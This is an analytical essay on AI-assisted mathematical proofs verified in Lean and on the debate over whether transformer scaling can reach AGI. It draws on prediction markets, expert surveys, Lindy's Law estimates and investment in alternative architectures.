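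Alpöge's letter, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the best account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and he led Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. For example, Claude worked out how long the argument's chain of mathematical transformations had to be. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

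Claude had done less well with less help. In August, Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it but found a new result on a related problem, which Anthropic's mathematicians then examined. The difference suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered a great deal in November. But the comparison isn't controlled, because other AI results had also opened up new approaches between August and November.

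Lean's role was to verify the proof, which runs to about 17 million lines of code, too many for people to check. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 files passed, and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean community also confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof.

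The invariant subspace problem needed less human guidance. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space linearly, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator never moves points out of. For example, the rule that doubles x and triples y in a plane keeps every point of the x-axis on the x-axis. The problem was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

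On December 2, Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction, which starts with finite-dimensional spaces of increasing size, each with an operator that sends every point to zero when applied enough times. It then links them with small disturbances and takes the limit. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) says that Anthropic credits both the paper and the Lean version to an internal Claude model. The company's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The auditors rebuilt the Lean proof, and three separate kernels accepted it. They also checked that the proof concerns Hilbert spaces, since mathematicians already knew of counterexamples in a broader class of spaces.

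Other results relied on Lean to different degrees:

- In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a polynomial formula can be reversed. As SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* notes, it fits in a single social media post, so anyone can check it with ordinary algebra.
- In November, a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits when quantum computers can have an exponential advantage. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), a researcher built the system and gave it the problem, and it found a full proof on the third day. Lean checked the proof afterwards.
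- Later that month, three computer scientists published a faster algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network. They credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, and said that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

Lean makes such results much more trustworthy. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) reports that mistakes led OpenAI to retract some of the 722 mathematics papers it released in October. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting by November 20, while several without one had.

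A certificate covers only the code, however. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a later study that found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. The Lean proof is probably a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

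### Whether tools make a model symbolic

Engineers can build symbolic rules into a model or let it call a symbolic program when needed. They can also use a program only during training to grade the model's answers, as when a lab uses Lean to reward correct proofs.

A next-token predictor can call symbolic tools such as Python or Lean without having a symbolic design itself, so the recipe reading can allow tools, just as it allows notes. The recipe reading would be false if AGI needed symbolic machinery inside the model, or a separate symbolic engine that did most of the reasoning, as AlphaGeometry's did.

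Marcus counts Claude Code as neurosymbolic and concludes that this, not scaling, is why it is better. His main evidence is a 3,167-line file in its leaked source code, which contains 486 branch points of the form "if this, then that". But nearly all software contains branches, and their number doesn't show how much they contribute to its reasoning. A better test would be to check which reduces performance more: using a weaker model with the same file, or simplifying the file and keeping the same model.

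Critics also accuse Marcus of retreating from "language models are the wrong approach" to "language models need a code interpreter". This is a bit unfair, because he wrote in 2018 that deep learning should remain one tool among many. Yet in 2025 he wrote that anybody who sees language models as a direct route to transformative AGI is "kidding themselves", which is a much stronger claim than saying that language models benefit from tools.

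The weaker claim, that exact programs make models more reliable, is right, and having a network multiply 400-digit numbers token by token would be wasteful. The stronger claim, that a network can't do abstract reasoning unless its designers build in symbols, has become hard to defend since models solved Olympiad problems in ordinary prose. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the Riemann proof depended on Alpöge, Lean and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people wrote over several years. This describes the Riemann proof fairly, but people found the main argument for the minimum spanning tree algorithm in a model's output and checked it themselves.

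Researchers could narrow the disagreement by taking away a model's tools, giving it plenty of room to write, and testing it on longer and longer versions of a rule-based task. They should measure accuracy per step, because a final score can be misleading. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi 36% of the time and the 12-disk version only 2% of the time, although it follows the rule equally well in both. If accuracy per step held steady far beyond the lengths in training, the network would have learned the rule. If it fell, the result would support Marcus's view.

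Labs could also vary when a model has access to Lean. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, asks whether OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in one go, with Lean checking them at the end, or went back and forth with Lean. In the first case the network found the proofs by itself, while in the second Lean helped find them. A lab could run the same model on the same open problems both ways, and a third time without Lean, and publish the failures as well as the successes. It would also have to say how much of the model's training used Lean.

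It is still unclear whether these abilities extend to fields without a proof checker. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and he compares the Riemann proof to the 1997 chess match, which in his view led to little else. Sutton cites the same match as a success for general methods. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* also raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would count against the recipe reading, but it would give little support to the neurosymbolic view, because nobody has written down exact rules for planning a wedding either.

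## What forecasters, surveys and investors expect

Labs may not build a design even if experiments show that it works. The AI researcher Jonathan Frankle has bet Sasha Rush, another AI researcher, that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027.

### Odds on the wager

Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market with 129 traders, put the chance that Frankle wins at 64% in April 2026, up from 56% in August 2025. The forecasting site Metaculus has a nearly identical question about language benchmarks, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art...?* (2024). The forecast there rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90% by February 2025 and 98% in October 2025, when it was based on 19 forecasters.

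The different dates don't explain the gap, since it was even wider when the readings were only two months apart. Hybrids are the obvious suspect. One Manifold trader asked whether models like Jamba, which mixes Mamba layers with attention, would count, and the proposition itself doesn't settle it. (A trader who asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, was told that they count if the experts are transformers.)

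Hybrids could explain the whole 34-point gap only if traders think it fairly likely both that a hybrid will lead and that it won't count. To estimate the chance that a hybrid leads, we can use Nathan Lambert's guess in Interconnects that the odds are about even that at least one of the three leading closed model families has recurrent layers. If the three labs decide independently and are equally likely to use such layers, each has about a 21% chance of using them, because 1 − 0.79³ is about 0.5. If they all make the same choice, the chance is 50%. So if no hybrid counted, hybrids could account for between 21 points and the full 34. If a hybrid had a 50% chance of counting, they would account for about 10 to 25 points.

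But Lambert calls the number "a total guess". He thinks a large lab would find the savings hard to ignore if they hold at that scale, but he also thinks the labs may already have something that is as efficient as recurrence and has more benefits.

The wager has lower odds than the Metaculus question, even though its term, "Transformer-like" models, seems more likely to include hybrids than Metaculus's "transformer models". If hybrids were the main worry, I would expect the wager to have the higher odds.

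Other Manifold markets state their rules more fully:

| Outcome | Chance | How the rules treat hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers stay dominant in deep learning until 2028 | 85% | Hybrids don't count against transformers |
| The most capable public multimodal model at the end of 2027 is transformer-like | 63% | Self-attention must be part of the core design |
| The first AGI is a transformer | 44% | Attention must do more than half of the mixing |

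The first row comes from Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, which had six traders, and the second from Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, which had ten. The odds fall as the rules on hybrids get stricter, but the three markets also cover different events. Prices also move easily in markets with so few traders. The price in Manifold's market on the first AGI fell from 51% to 44% in three weeks of February 2026.

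Hybrids probably explain part of the gap, and weak incentives may explain the rest. A trader who agreed with Metaculus could have bought shares at 0.64 with a 98% chance of paying 1, for an expected profit of 53%. With real money at stake, someone would probably have bought shares until the price rose.

The wager ends in January, less than a month away, and the Metaculus figure looks closer to the truth. The best open-weight models all keep some attention, so Rush would need a closed lab to reveal a leading model that is clearly not transformer-like. But a win for Frankle would be weak evidence about whether AGI can be reached without transformers, because the first undisputed AGI may come years after the wager ends.

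### What the AAAI survey asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community, and 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people. If the sample were random, even 147 answers (31% of respondents) would give a margin of error of only about 7 points. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because researchers with strong doubts about scaling may have been more eager to take part.

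The question also leaves a lot open. Three researchers could all answer "very unlikely" for these reasons:

- One expects AGI to need a better recurrent layer.
- One expects it to need training that continues after release.
- One expects it to need a separate logic engine that does most of the reasoning.

Only the third clearly disagrees with the recipe reading, and the first might even agree with the no-transformer reading. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows the result to language models, although the question covered all current approaches.

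Another answer in the survey counts more against the recipe reading. Asked what share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would need, 61.8% of respondents said at least half. But the panel finished in spring 2025, before general models solved Olympiad problems in ordinary prose, and some respondents might answer differently now.

Experts also have a mixed record on this kind of question. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed them on which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that 47.9% chose cognitive science, 39.6% neural networks and 35.5% large datasets (respondents could pick several). Neural networks trained on large datasets have since come much closer to AGI than anything drawn from cognitive science. To the respondents' credit, 32.5% chose methods that were completely unknown at the time.

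Experts remain divided or doubtful in more recent reports. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) describes a November study, not a poll, in which a panel of experts says that scaling is hitting limits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats whether scaling is sufficient as one of the main disputes behind AGI forecasts. It also describes a more pessimistic view that current architectures can't reach AGI or invent the architectures that would.

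### Scott Alexander's estimate

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses Lindy's Law to estimate how long a new paradigm might take to arrive, if the pessimists are right that AGI needs one. Lindy's Law is a rule of thumb that things that have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more.

Let T be the number of years an era has lasted so far. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the era's life, then

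P(the era ends within t more years) = t / (T + t)

The formula gives a 50% chance that the next breakthrough comes within a period as long as the time since the last one, and a 25% chance that it comes within a third of that period. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so there is a 25% chance of something equally revolutionary within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, and counting from then changes those figures to about five and sixteen years.

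His purpose is to show that needing a new paradigm doesn't put AGI safely far away, and for that the estimate works reasonably well. It is less useful for predicting architectures, because the answer depends so much on where the era starts. These are some of the landmarks on Alexander's own list:

| Start of the era | Years so far | 25% chance of ending within |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years |
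| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months |
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 | 8 months |

The natural choice for the no-transformer reading is 2017. The choice is much less clear for the recipe reading, because next-token prediction is older than the transformer and large-scale RL on checkable tasks is newer.

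The rule also considers only elapsed time. As a made-up example, suppose research effort has doubled every three years since 2017. If the first three years count as 1 unit of effort, the next two periods add 2 and 4, for a total of 7, and the coming three years will add 8. Measured in effort rather than years, the chance of a new paradigm in the next three years is 8/15, or 53%, instead of 25%. Alexander similarly expects progress to be faster than the rule predicts, because the field is growing and AI will soon contribute to it, and he treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait.

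But he also gives a reason to expect a longer wait. Labs have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with more computing. If scaling stalled, he thinks they would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have. On this view, whether scaling still works matters much more than the transformer's age.

### Altman, Patel and Erdil

Dubach reports in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience of students he would bet on another architecture "as big of a gain" over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that scaling won't reach AGI. The quoted words don't imply that, because another gain of that size would show that transformers are inefficient, not that they can't reach AGI.

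Altman's remark slightly supports the idea that AGI could be reached without transformers, because he expects a replacement for them to exist and advised his audience to look for it with AI's help. How strong that support is depends on whether anyone finds the replacement before AGI arrives.

Buntz, in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, quotes Patel as saying in November 2026 that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published the same month, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. This is a large change from 2025, when he told Patel that AGI was about three decades away.

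Neither forecast specifies an architecture, but Alexander's rule gives a rough idea of what each implies for transformers. Under the rule, the transformer era has a 31% chance (4/13) of ending within four years, by about 2030, and a 61% chance (14/23) of ending by 2040. Both figures are probably too high if "without transformers" rules out any attention layers, because whatever ends the era might keep a few.

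If AGI arrives early, it is therefore more likely to be a transformer. But if Patel is right, AI systems will soon do much of the search for new architectures, and four years could then produce as many new designs as several decades used to. That would also prove wrong the pessimists who think systems built on current architectures can't invent their successors.

### Money behind the alternatives

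Some well-known researchers have left large labs to look for a replacement, including LeCun, whose AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told an interviewer that the field is back in an "age of research". His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, but it has said very little about its methods, so it may not be building a replacement.

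Jerry Tworek, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini, founded Core Automation. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 describes their plans in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). Tworek once thought large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece and that AGI might arrive in 2025. He changed his mind because gains in the lab didn't fully carry over to messier problems outside it, and he now wants an architecture that keeps learning after release. Anil thinks a transformer has too few layers for hard problems and that chain of thought is an inefficient workaround.

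They don't insist on dropping the transformer entirely, and Anil says that an architecture that runs badly on real hardware has no practical value. If they succeed, the result could still contain attention, predict tokens and train on GPUs, though newspapers will probably call it a new paradigm.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a similar middle position. A Manifold market quotes him as expecting one or two more breakthroughs, such as continual learning, with large foundation models still a key part of the final system. Nine traders in that market gave 50% to breakthroughs that build on transformers, 7% to transformers alone, 5% to another kind of foundation model such as Mamba, and 38% to a full paradigm change.

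The sums raised are large for young companies but small for the industry. AMI's first billion would have covered about a day and a half of buyers' spending on AI chips in late 2025. Investors can also back a rival without thinking it will probably win. If a stake bought for $1 billion had a 5% chance of becoming worth $100 billion (again, invented figures), it would be worth $5 billion on average.

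### Joining the conditions

The full prediction combines several conditions, and each extra one can only lower its probability. In an example with invented figures, the first AGI has a 95% chance of training on GPUs or similar chips, an 80% chance of writing one token at a time, an 80% chance of needing no separate symbolic engine or brain-like learning, and a 15% chance of containing no softmax attention. If these conditions were independent, the probability of meeting the first three would be 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 61%, and adding the fourth would cut it to about 9%.

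They aren't independent, however, because they all depend on whether scaling keeps working. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it does. The invented figures below average out to the ones above, and the conditions are independent within each column:

| Condition | Scaling works | Scaling stalls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs or similar chips | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| One token at a time | 95% | 45% | 80% |
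| No symbolic engine or brain-like learning | 95% | 45% | 80% |
| No softmax attention | 6% | 36% | 15% |
| First three together | 88% | 18% | 67% |
| All four together | 5% | 6% | 6% |

The first three conditions tend to hold or fail together, and accounting for this raises their joint probability from 61% to 67%. The fourth is less likely when the other three hold, so the probability of all four falls from 9% to 6%. Labs have little reason to remove attention if scaling works, and if it stalls, they have more reason to remove it but also to abandon the rest of their current approach.

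Some conditions also overlap by definition. A forecaster who requires training on GPUs has already ruled out training on optical, quantum and neuromorphic machines. Multiplying by a separate probability for each exclusion would count the same risk several times and make the prediction look less likely than it is.
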